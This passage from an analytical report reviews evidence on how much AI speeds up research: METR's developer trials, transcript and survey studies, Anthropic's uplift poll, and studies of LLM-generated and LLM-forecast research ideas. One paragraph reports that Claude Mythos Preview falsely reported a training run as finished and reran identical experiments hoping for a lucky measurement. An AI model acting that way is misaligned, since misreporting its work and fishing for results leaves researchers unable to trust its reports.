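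This is close to the selection model, and results from one can be translated into the other. Picking one idea from 100 using forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 gives an expected quality of 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75. A team choosing on quality alone would get a result between those for T = 2 and T = 3. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a T of about 9. Doubling the correlation can therefore raise expected quality more than tripling the number of ideas a team compares perfectly.

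In the AI Futures Project's formula, doubling taste doubles research effort however many experiments the project can run, while in the selection model, taste loses its value as the number of tests approaches the number of ideas. Multiplying by taste is probably a reasonable approximation for a frontier laboratory, which can think of far more large experiments than it can run. It is less accurate for a team that tests hundreds of small changes, and it could be misleading if the use of agents meant that most experiments were small.

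METR questions whether research taste is separate from coding skill. Its simpler model has no term for taste, partly because METR sees early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires. An agent that can plan a week of programming has to decide which approach to try first, and one that can plan a month has to make bigger choices of the same kind. If METR is right, taste should improve as coding does. But if taste is a separate skill that people learn from years of seeing experiments succeed and fail, agents could write all the code and still pick poor projects. METR's model also leaves out the superhuman taste that might come later, and METR warns that progress could be faster than the model predicts if AI acquires it.

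According to the AI Futures Project, what happens after AI has automated coding depends largely on AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments. Better AI has better taste and gets more out of the same experiments, which leads to still better AI. Meanwhile, improvements get harder to find. With the median settings of December 2025, this difficulty outweighs the gains from taste. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. In 38 per cent of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The results vary widely because nobody knows how quickly AI's taste improves. The group estimated this from how fast AI systems had moved from ordinary to top human performance on other measures, which may not carry over to choosing experiments.

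The group has since looked for firmer evidence on coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a way to use uplift to forecast when coding will be automated. They subtract 1 from the measured speed-up, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend until companies would rather lose their human software engineers than do without AI for coding. The method depends on good measurements of uplift and does not measure taste directly.

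The group's forecasts changed sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can fully replace human researchers, including their taste, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They were responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. In the invented project, faster coding alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.8. An acceleration of about that size could therefore occur whether the AI has good taste or none, so finding out which is true requires testing taste itself.

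## Measuring how much coding assistants speed up individual researchers

The calculations so far took the speedup in coding as given. Measuring it requires knowing how long the same work would have taken without AI, but people rarely do the same task twice. A randomised trial estimates that time from similar tasks that people did without AI. Having a language model guess the time from a record of the work, or asking the people who did it, costs less, but both methods are more prone to error.

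Researchers have not settled on what to measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity or something close to it in studies of coding assistants. A typical study used five. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's developers, most of the evidence is self-reported by developers and may not match what they ship.

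### Randomised trials

The early trials tested GitHub Copilot, which at first mainly suggested the next few lines of code. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises the best-known trials. In one, programmers assigned to build the same small web server were 55.8 per cent more productive with Copilot. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, access to Copilot increased completed tasks by 26 per cent, and less experienced developers gained more.

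A small web server is an easy case for AI, because the programmer starts from nothing and thousands of similar programs exist. METR designed its early 2025 trial around harder, more typical work. It recruited 16 experienced developers from well-known open-source projects, who brought a total of 246 real tasks of about two hours each from code they already maintained. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Since every developer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

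Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was available. The developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20 per cent, so they were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

The slowdown result is now out of date. According to Anthropic's account of METR's measurements, Claude models from early 2025 could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and models a year later could complete tasks that take 12 hours. The developers in the trial also knew their own code very well, which probably left less for the AI to contribute. METR attributes part of the developers' misjudgment to their inexperience with AI. The trial is still the best evidence that people can badly misjudge their own speedup, but it is much weaker evidence of how much agents speed up a researcher today.

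In August 2025, METR began trying to repeat the measurement with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published the estimates and its reasons for not trusting them. In the table, a speed of 1 means AI made no difference.

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
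| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. The bigger problem was that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of the developers who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

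A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers hold back a few tasks. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Suppose a developer has two such tasks and eight others that take two hours with or without AI. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a 2.8-fold speedup. If the developer submits only the other eight, the trial finds no speedup. METR says that the selection seems to affect only a minority of tasks and developers, which limits the bias. That is only partly reassuring, because the missing tasks are the ones AI speeds up most.

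Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR had assigned them to the no-AI condition, and one developer finished none of his or her no-AI tasks. If developers abandon the hardest tasks first, the completed tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR concludes that AI probably did speed these developers up by early 2026, but that the trial provides very little evidence of how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data to estimate how large the hidden effect might be. Over the whole sample, AI made developers 6 per cent faster. The speedup was 12 per cent on tasks where they had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. TFD arrived at a speedup of about 20 per cent by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the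 missing ones resembled the highest gainers in the sample. But nobody can infer the speedup on the missing tasks from the tasks that developers submitted. If the missing tasks were like the 20-hour ones, even TFD's deliberately generous adjustment is too small.

### Time saved in recorded sessions

Transcripts of work with an agent cover the tasks that developers kept out of the trial. In another study, METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its own technical staff had produced in January 2026, and calculated for each person and day:

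time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

METR measured the time spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and adding up those in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was directing several agents. To estimate the time the work would have taken without AI, METR used one language model to shorten each transcript and another to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. This estimate excluded failed or abandoned work and the work of setting up the agents.

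The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats each person's factor as a soft upper bound on that person's uplift because several things inflate the factor.

People use an agent on tasks where they expect it to help, so the transcripts don't cover the rest of their day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding, sped up by a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, so the speedup for the whole day is a factor of 2.5.

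The transcripts also contain work that people did only because AI made it easy. In a small sample from one staff member, such work made up about 47 per cent of the estimated hours that all the work would have taken without AI. If all of this extra work was worthless, an estimated speedup of 4 times would fall to about 2.1 times.

The estimates of time without AI were probably too long as well. METR compared the language model's estimates with 34 human estimates and found that they were usually within a factor of two or three, and more often too high than too low. The model's estimates were for a general engineer, while the staff mostly did work they specialised in. When several staff members estimated their own savings, they all gave figures lower than the calculated factor.

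The measured time with AI may be too short, because someone who reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing adds little or nothing to the count. This could matter a good deal for a researcher whose job has shifted towards checking.

One transcript had a factor of 196. The person typed two messages, and the agent evaluated 23 software tools against a written specification, a task the language model estimated would take an engineer 13 hours. The agent may well have saved someone 13 hours, but only if someone would otherwise have evaluated all 23 tools by hand.

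The bound is soft because help outside coding could in principle save more time, although METR doubts this was true of its staff. Much of the variation between staff members correlated with how many agents they ran at once. The person with the highest factor averaged 2.3 main agents and used Claude Code for 11 hours a day, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5 agents. Seven people are too few to tell whether parallel agents caused the savings, and someone who works 11-hour days with an agent probably differs from colleagues in other ways too.

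### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

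One of METR's examples shows how the answers can differ so much. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and does the other 36 hours of work as usual. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the academic can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast, even if the website is worth almost nothing.

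METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift in a note from May. Uplift on old tasks is how much AI speeds up the work people did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much AI speeds up the work they do now. Uplift in value compares the value of the old and new work.

Suppose a document takes one hour to write and a code change takes five, and AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour. A developer who splits a ten-hour day evenly between the two tasks used to produce five documents and one code change, and now produces five of each.

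| Day's output | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 5 documents, 1 code change | 10 | 6 | 1.7 |
| New: 5 documents, 5 code changes | 30 | 10 | 3.0 |

If the value of a day is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from √5 to √25, an uplift of 2.2. Other formulas give other answers. If documents and code changes were useful only in the old proportion of five to one, the uplift in value would be 1.7. In general, under METR's assumptions:

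uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The first measure leaves out what she gains by shifting towards work that AI has made quick. The last one counts as savings hours that she would never have spent on the work without AI. The same problem applies to the researcher who had an agent write four times as much code, with extra charts and tests. Her figures of 1.8 and 3.6 were uplift on old and new tasks, respectively. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people take on only because AI has made it easy.

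The ranking assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. METR's first trial is a reason to doubt that. Someone who wrongly believes that AI speeds up a task may spend more time on it and produce less of value.

Questions about value are better for judging research progress, but they're harder to answer. In METR's survey, two value questions should have drawn nearly equivalent answers but didn't. METR's staff reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. Two had public work that METR could check, and METR is confident that both overstated the gain.

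Looking back, the respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial measured a slowdown at about that time. The respondents were different people doing different work, so both figures could be right, but 1.3 is close to the speedup that the trial's developers wrongly believed they had. Those developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents exaggerate as much, the uplift in value for March 2026 would be about 0.9 to 1.3 instead of 1.4 to 2. That correction is probably too large for people who have now used agents for months, but no newer study has compared beliefs with measurements closely enough to provide a better one.

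### Anthropic's poll of its researchers

The highest well-known estimate comes from Anthropic, which in March 2026 polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would without any AI.

Anthropic says the true uplift was probably somewhat lower than respondents reported. Many may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the exact wording, and the company cites METR's evidence that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic still considers it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

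The poll asked only about projects people would have worked on anyway, so the answers should exclude the unnecessary website, but not the unnecessary charts inside a worthwhile project. In its note on the three kinds of uplift, METR makes the same objection to an earlier Anthropic estimate based on chats with Claude. People can shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most without leaving the category the researchers are counting.

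Amdahl's law offers another check. If a researcher spends half her time coding, even instant coding would only double her output. For a true 4x uplift, AI would have to save three-quarters of her total time, including much of the time she spends planning, reading and interpreting results. That isn't impossible with current models, and Anthropic's staff do use Claude for more than code. But faster coding alone can't produce the 4x uplift unless the extra code replaces some of the other work.

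Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives another reason for caution. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company checked only the positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that people had underrated.

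*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for publishing the fourfold figure without explaining what it meant. A gain equivalent to having four times the staff would be less useful than one equivalent to staff working four times as fast, because people working in parallel can't fully replace one person working quickly. Redwood asks how much faster employees without AI would have to work at everything, including meetings, to be as useful to Anthropic as they are with it. Its low-confidence guess was about 1.55 times as fast, and about 1.75 times for engineering work alone.

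The two numbers differ by more than a factor of two, and neither comes from an experiment. METR's July calculation, which starts from the amount of code Anthropic produces, gives a figure in between, around 2.5, though others at METR disagree with it. A reasonable reading is that AI was giving Anthropic's researchers a real uplift by the spring of 2026, probably below 4, and that nobody outside the company can say much more. Redwood Research would rather have careful answers from a few employees who understand the definitions than quick ones from a representative sample. METR recommends asking managers, who have to decide what AI tools are worth paying for.

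### Weak autonomous research and faster feedback

Measuring uplift matters partly because AI could speed up a laboratory well before it can do research alone, as AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*. People often measure AI's effect on research by giving it longer and longer projects to complete without help, which Paleka thinks is the wrong test for the near future.

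He starts from the parts of research that are hard to automate, such as taste and coming up with ideas. Nobody quite knows how to train a model for them, because it takes a long time to find out whether an idea was good. But researchers learn by repeatedly turning an idea into code, running an experiment and looking at the result, and AI can shorten this loop without supplying the idea. It can turn instructions into code, fix small problems that stop a run, look for bugs, point out odd patterns in the data and warn when an experiment goes wrong.

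Paleka expects companies to train AI to do these tasks well sooner, because the tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, many examples are easy to collect, and it is usually clear whether the AI did them well. Where it isn't clear, companies can record what their own researchers type and train models to imitate it. So an AI that fails at whole projects could still make the researchers who use it much faster.

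Anthropic's evidence fits his main point. The system card that reports an uplift of around 4 also says that Mythos Preview does not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. Even if the real uplift was only 1.5, the model was speeding up people whose jobs it couldn't do alone.

Coding assistants don't always save time. In METR's first trial, developers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI to write code. Writing instructions, waiting for the output and correcting it can take longer than writing the code by hand.

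The "nothing" in Paleka's title is also too strong, since some of the weaknesses that stop an AI from doing research alone affect the small tasks too. In one session described in the system card, Mythos Preview reported that a training run had finished because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. In another, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. Monitoring runs is on Paleka's list, and a researcher who can't rely on the AI to do it has to check the runs herself. Poor results on autonomous research are therefore some evidence about how much a researcher can delegate, but they are a poor guide to how much AI speeds her up.

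None of these studies measured the loop. The trials timed software tasks, the transcripts give hours saved in assisted sessions, and poll respondents answered questions about output. In the sliding-window project, cutting 11 days of writing and debugging to one would halve the time to an answer, from 20 working days to 10. With the three-week queue for chips included, the time would fall from 35 working days to 25, a speedup of only 1.4 times. Testing Paleka's argument properly would require recording the time between asking a question and having an answer that colleagues trust.

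### A trial for research work

A newer trial, reported in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (June 2026), is closer to research than the software trials are. Participants try to reproduce the results of published papers. One group can use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, with the GPT-5.4 model. The other can use ordinary websites but no generative AI, and has to add a term to every Google search to suppress the AI summary. Everyone works in an identical software environment, and an attempt that takes more than three hours counts as a failure.

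Fixed tasks prevent participants from withholding tasks they would hate to do without AI. But they leave out choosing the question, which is a large part of research, and the choice of papers determines how well the tasks suit an agent. The time limit keeps costs down but hides the size of large gains. If a reproduction takes one hour with AI and 12 without, the trial records a success with AI and a failure without it, so a 12-fold speedup looks the same as a fourfold one.

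No frontier laboratory appears to have published a randomised trial on its own researchers. A laboratory planning one would first have to decide whether to randomise tasks, projects or people. Randomising tasks works poorly for research because the tasks in a project depend on one another. If an agent writes the training code on Monday, the researcher's analysis on Tuesday depends on that code, even if Tuesday's task is assigned to be done without AI. Randomising whole projects avoids most of this contamination. Randomising people for a month or two would reduce it further and prevent them from choosing tasks based on whether AI is allowed, but METR warns that this design makes it a bigger problem when people refuse altogether, and that it takes more participants to detect an effect.

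How many projects a trial needs depends on how much their durations vary. If s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of project time and u is the true speedup, a common rule of thumb gives:

projects per group ≈ 16 × s² / (ln u)²

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Take s = 1, so that a project one standard deviation longer than average takes 2.7 times as long. Detecting a twofold speedup then requires about 33 projects per group, a 1.5-fold speedup 97, and a 1.2-fold speedup 481. Asking researchers to predict each project's length before random assignment, as METR did with its developers' tasks, helps. If the predictions reduce the unexplained variation to s = 0.6, the numbers fall to 12, 35 and 173. A large laboratory could therefore test whether its researchers work twice as fast, but it would struggle to detect a modest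 gain.

The outcome measured should be whether a research question was answered. Lines of code would be a poor substitute, since developers in METR's first trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many when they could use AI. Before each project starts, the researcher could write down what she wants to know and what evidence would settle it. Reviewers who don't know whether she used AI would later judge whether she had settled it and rate how valuable the answer is. Independent researchers should also check some projects from both groups months later, because otherwise a quick but wrong result would count as a gain. The laboratory should record the researcher's hours and the calendar time separately.

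The laboratory could choose the projects at random from a list that researchers wrote before they knew about the trial. Half of the list might come from plans written before agents were good, and half from current plans. The old plans would give something like METR's uplift on old tasks, and the current plans something like its uplift on new tasks, so the uplift in value should lie somewhere between the two. Old plans that still haven't been carried out may be the ones nobody thought worth doing, so the lower figure, which comes from those plans, would need to be interpreted with some care.

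Timing one task at a time gives misleading results when agents work in parallel. Suppose three tasks take two hours each by hand, and a researcher runs three agents at once and finishes all the tasks after two and a half hours. If she times each task from start to finish, AI appears to make every task take 25 per cent longer, although she has done six hours of work in two and a half. METR suggests letting participants work on several tasks at once or giving them larger ones. For research, it might be simplest to give each person several projects and a fixed period, then count the accepted answers.

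Each researcher in the trial needs a fixed allowance of computing power. Otherwise the researchers with agents will probably start more runs and lengthen the queue for everyone. The measured speedup would then be larger partly because the extra runs had slowed down the comparison group. A fixed allowance may also hide what agents could do with more chips, so the laboratory might want to try two sizes of allowance.

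Refusals remain the hardest problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift in terms of access to AI, which most researchers will no longer give up. A laboratory could avoid this problem by comparing models instead, giving a new model to a random half of its researchers for six weeks while the rest keep the previous one. Few researchers would refuse that, and it would measure what the new model adds, though not how much AI had already sped up their work before the trial.

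## Testing whether language models can supply and pick good ideas

Even if AI speeds up coding, someone must still decide what to try. A language model could help by proposing ideas or by picking the better ones from a list, and it might be good at one and poor at the other. Researchers test proposals by mixing a model's ideas with people's and asking experts to judge them without knowing which are which, ideally after somebody has carried them out. They test picking by asking a model which of two ideas did better, using results it has not had access to.

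### Judging proposals on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran an early large comparison of the first kind. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the part of machine learning that deals with text, and gave each ten days to write one proposal. All the proposals were about prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better answers. Prompting experiments need little computing power, so other people could carry out the ideas later.

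The AI proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. For each of seven topics, it searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, dropped the near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. One set of 49 AI proposals came from the top of this ranking. For a second set, Si picked the best proposals by hand. A language model then rewrote all the human and AI proposals in the same style, and 79 reviewers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written what.

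The reviewers gave the AI proposals 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The hand-picked AI proposals got 5.81. These differences held up in every analysis Si and colleagues tried. The AI proposals scored slightly lower on feasibility and slightly higher on overall quality (4.85 against 4.68), but both gaps were small enough that they could be due to chance.

The reviewers were comparing selected AI ideas with fairly ordinary human ones. The AI proposals had ranked first in a large pool, while 37 of the 49 human writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. The result therefore does not quite show that language models had better ideas than researchers, as many people took it to mean. A laboratory would care more about how the best AI ideas compare with the best human ones.

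The reviewers' scores were also not very reliable. Their overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and hardly at all with those for feasibility (0.10). When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed 56 per cent of the time on which ideas were among the best and which among the worst. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the same measure gives 72 per cent for finished papers submitted to a large machine learning conference.

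### What happened when people carried the ideas out

The same group then paid 43 researchers to carry out one proposal each, assigned at random within their preferred topics (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*). Nineteen got a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details of the experiment, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects.

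The table compares the average scores of the same 43 ideas before and after somebody carried them out.

| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every measure and ended up below the human ideas, which kept their scores on everything except overall quality.

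The data don't establish that human ideas were better than AI ideas after execution. With each idea counted once, none of the differences between the two groups is statistically significant. Several become significant if each review counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. The larger fall in the AI scores is much better supported, since it compares each idea's scores before and after execution and is significant on all four measures.

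Some of that fall would probably have happened even without any experiments. The 24 AI ideas in the second study had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, while the AI ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. These ideas had probably been a little lucky with their first reviewers, and new reviewers would have scored them lower anyway. But luck of that size explains only roughly half a point of the 1.9-point drop.

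Si and colleagues looked for other explanations. The AI proposals often called for studies with expensive human judges. One planned to recruit native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, and reviewers of the proposal were excited about that part. The person who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and the new reviewers marked the project down for it. Six of the 24 AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, compared with none of the human ideas. But removing those six doesn't change the result.

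Most of the gap seems to come from the information reviewers had. When they read a proposal, they tended to assume the method would work and judge how interesting that would be. Once there were results, they could see that a method barely beat a simple prompt, used too much computing power, or had been compared only with weak alternatives.

For both kinds of idea, scores given before execution were mostly weak predictors of scores given afterwards, and for excitement about the AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. A laboratory that picks projects by asking experts which proposals look exciting may therefore gain very little by doing so, and with AI proposals it could even pick the wrong ones. This finding about expert judgment probably applies to newer models too. But the scores themselves are for a 2024 model's ideas about prompting, so they are weak evidence of what a late-2026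 model would propose for training a large model.

### Thousands of ideas that resemble each other

A language model can write 4,000 ideas while a researcher writes one. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct, even though the prompt listed earlier titles and asked the model not to repeat them. The share of new ideas in each batch kept falling until the number of distinct ideas levelled off. The exact number depends on the cutoff Si and colleagues chose between a duplicate and a variation, which they set by inspecting examples. Under the selection model described earlier, the best of 4,000 independent ideas is about 3.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 200 is about 2.7 above.

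The ideas left after removing duplicates may still be less varied than people's. In 2026, researchers tested this with 37,802 AI-generated ideas in AI and machine learning. The ideas came from six language models in four agent frameworks, programs that control when a model searches the literature, drafts an idea and revises it. The researchers grouped published papers into research areas by shared references and gave the agents a few papers from one area as a starting point. They then compared the agents' ideas with human papers from the same area, and with later human papers that built on the same starting papers.

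To measure concentration, researchers convert each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Each idea is then a point in space, and a set of ideas is concentrated if its points lie close together. The AI ideas were substantially more concentrated than the human papers and stayed much closer to the starting papers than later human work did.

A larger study of the same design, with 219,655 ideas from 12 scientific fields, found the same pattern. The agents proposed a method that was absent from the starting papers in about 90 per cent of the ideas, but a new question in only about 10 per cent.

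Part of the difference may come from the set-up. An agent that starts from five papers has less to draw on than a person who has read hundreds, and agents that could search for more papers moved further from their starting point. The human papers had also been selected partly for being different, since journals and conferences reject work that looks too much like earlier work, while the AI ideas had not been filtered at all. A fairer comparison would use the ideas that researchers jot down and mostly abandon, but nobody collects those.

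Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate AI-generated ideas derived from their own recent papers, and 6,749 replied. Models that answer without first reasoning at length produced a narrow range of ideas. The scientists worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, so the result may not apply to machine learning.

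*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) argues for comparing whole collections of ideas in this way, instead of scoring ideas one at a time. This seems right, because a reviewer who reads a single proposal can't tell that the model has written 30 others much like it. A model can therefore score well on novelty in a blind review and still add little to a lab's list of ideas.

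Sutskever told Patel that models from different companies resemble each other because they pre-train on the same data, and that differences appear only in later training. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. On this view, a laboratory that bought proposals from three companies wouldn't have three independent sources. Sutskever also doubted that copies of himself would add much, since you want people who think differently. He suggested making agents compete, because an agent that can see what the others are working on has a reason to try something else.

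Concentrated ideas can still be useful. The sliding-window researcher may want a change of technique for a problem she has already chosen, which is what these agents seem to produce. They seem less likely to suggest working on a different problem.

### Predicting which of two ideas will do better

A laboratory with many similar ideas needs to know which to try first. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of judgement on pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules. The forecaster read a description of each method, without results, and predicted which had won on most of the paper's benchmarks. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, so that differences between laboratories' set-ups wouldn't determine which one won.

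Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a search tool limited to papers from before June 2024. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than that, and it was right 77 per cent of the time. Without this training, GPT-4.1 was right about 52 per cent of the time, and other leading models from that period did about as badly.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but this comparison is slightly unfair. Each model answered every question twice, with the order of the two ideas swapped, and an inconsistent pair of answers counted as wrong. Tossing a coin each time would score 25 per cent under this rule, not 50. The untrained models may have had some ability to pick the better idea but lost marks because the order affected their answers.

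The comparison with people used 45 harder pairs of ideas from natural language processing, each judged by five experts. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent) and the trained model on 29 (64.4 per cent). When Wen and colleagues counted only the best expert on each topic, chosen in hindsight, the human score rose to 27. The experts spent about nine minutes per pair on other people's ideas, whereas a researcher choosing her own next project has weeks of background and perhaps a small trial run. The test therefore shows that experts are poor at quick forecasts from a description, but not that the model has better research taste.

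Published papers are also an unrepresentative sample. Researchers mostly write up ideas that worked, and they do so after seeing the results, so the description of an idea might reveal that it won. Wen and colleagues checked for several such clues. The model did about as well when the newer idea had lost, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it. It slightly favored longer and more complicated ideas. They concede they can't rule out other clues.

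Unpublished ideas avoid most of these problems. Wen and colleagues tested the model on 33 usable pairs from projects that researchers had carried out for the ideation studies. Each pair compared a new idea with the standard method it was meant to beat. The model correctly predicted which would do better in 21 pairs, or 63.6 per cent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time. If most of the new ideas failed, always picking the standard method would also have scored well.

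How much would such a forecaster be worth? In the selection model, a forecast whose correlation with true quality is ρ picks the better of two random ideas with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 77 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75, and 64 per cent to one a little over 0.4. Even the lower accuracy, if real, would be very useful. For a team that can test 10 of its 100 ideas, a correlation of 0.4 raises the best result from 1.5 standard deviations above the average to about 2.1, roughly the same gain as testing four times as many ideas at random.

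Forecasting may also come to need little computing power. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tries the same task with much smaller models, trained on results from public leaderboards. A laboratory could run a model of that size on every idea on its list. Like papers, however, leaderboards leave out the ideas that nobody thought worth submitting.

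### Anthropic's next-step test

Besides choosing between finished proposals, research taste consists largely of small decisions within a project, such as whether to keep looking for a bug or give up on the approach. Anthropic tested these decisions using its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. The sessions were open-ended investigations, for instance into why a model scored badly on a benchmark.

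In each session, Anthropic found a moment where the researcher took an unhelpful detour before getting back on track, collecting 129 moments in total. Various Claude models then saw only the work up to that point and proposed the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step proposed by Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51 per cent of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent.

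In all 129 moments, the researcher is known to have chosen badly, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview makes better decisions than Anthropic's researchers. Similarly, if a weaker chess player were shown only a stronger player's blunders and asked for other moves, many of the suggestions would be better than the moves the stronger player made.

Anthropic acknowledges this, and in a footnote reports a second test on 127 moments where the researcher's move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 per cent of those cases. That sample is also biased, this time in the researcher's favour, so neither figure shows how often the judge would prefer the models' suggestions in ordinary decisions.

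Suppose, though, that every decision were of one kind or the other, and that a fraction q were detours. The judge would then prefer the model's step in

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of all cases. If a fifth of a researcher's decisions are detours, that comes to 29 per cent. For the model to win half the time, 68 per cent of her decisions would have to be detours, and a researcher who goes wrong that often is unlikely to keep her job. (Anthropic doesn't say which models the 20 per cent covers, so this is only a rough guide.)

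Hindsight probably explains some of the gap between 64 and 20 per cent. In the first test, the judge has information showing that the researcher's choice failed, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, so the judge compares a known failure with a plausible plan. In the second test, the judge has information showing that the researcher's step worked, which favours the researcher. A Claude judge may also favour other Claude models' writing style, though the second test rules out the simplest form of that bias, in which the judge always prefers the model's suggestion.

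The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either number alone, because both models faced the same moments and the same kind of judge, so most of these biases should affect them about equally. On 129 moments, the rise is about 17 extra wins, which is probably more than chance but not by a wide margin. It suggests that models were getting better at spotting when an investigation is heading the wrong way, at least as judged by another Claude. A second opinion could be valuable to a researcher when she is about to waste an afternoon, even if she ignores it the rest of the time, but she doesn't know which moments those are.

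A better test would pick moments at random, before anyone knew how the session ended. It would carry out both the researcher's step and the model's, and have people judge what was learned from each without knowing whose step it was. That would have taken far too much work when a person had to do it all, but coding agents may have made it practical.

### Whether good ideas are scarce

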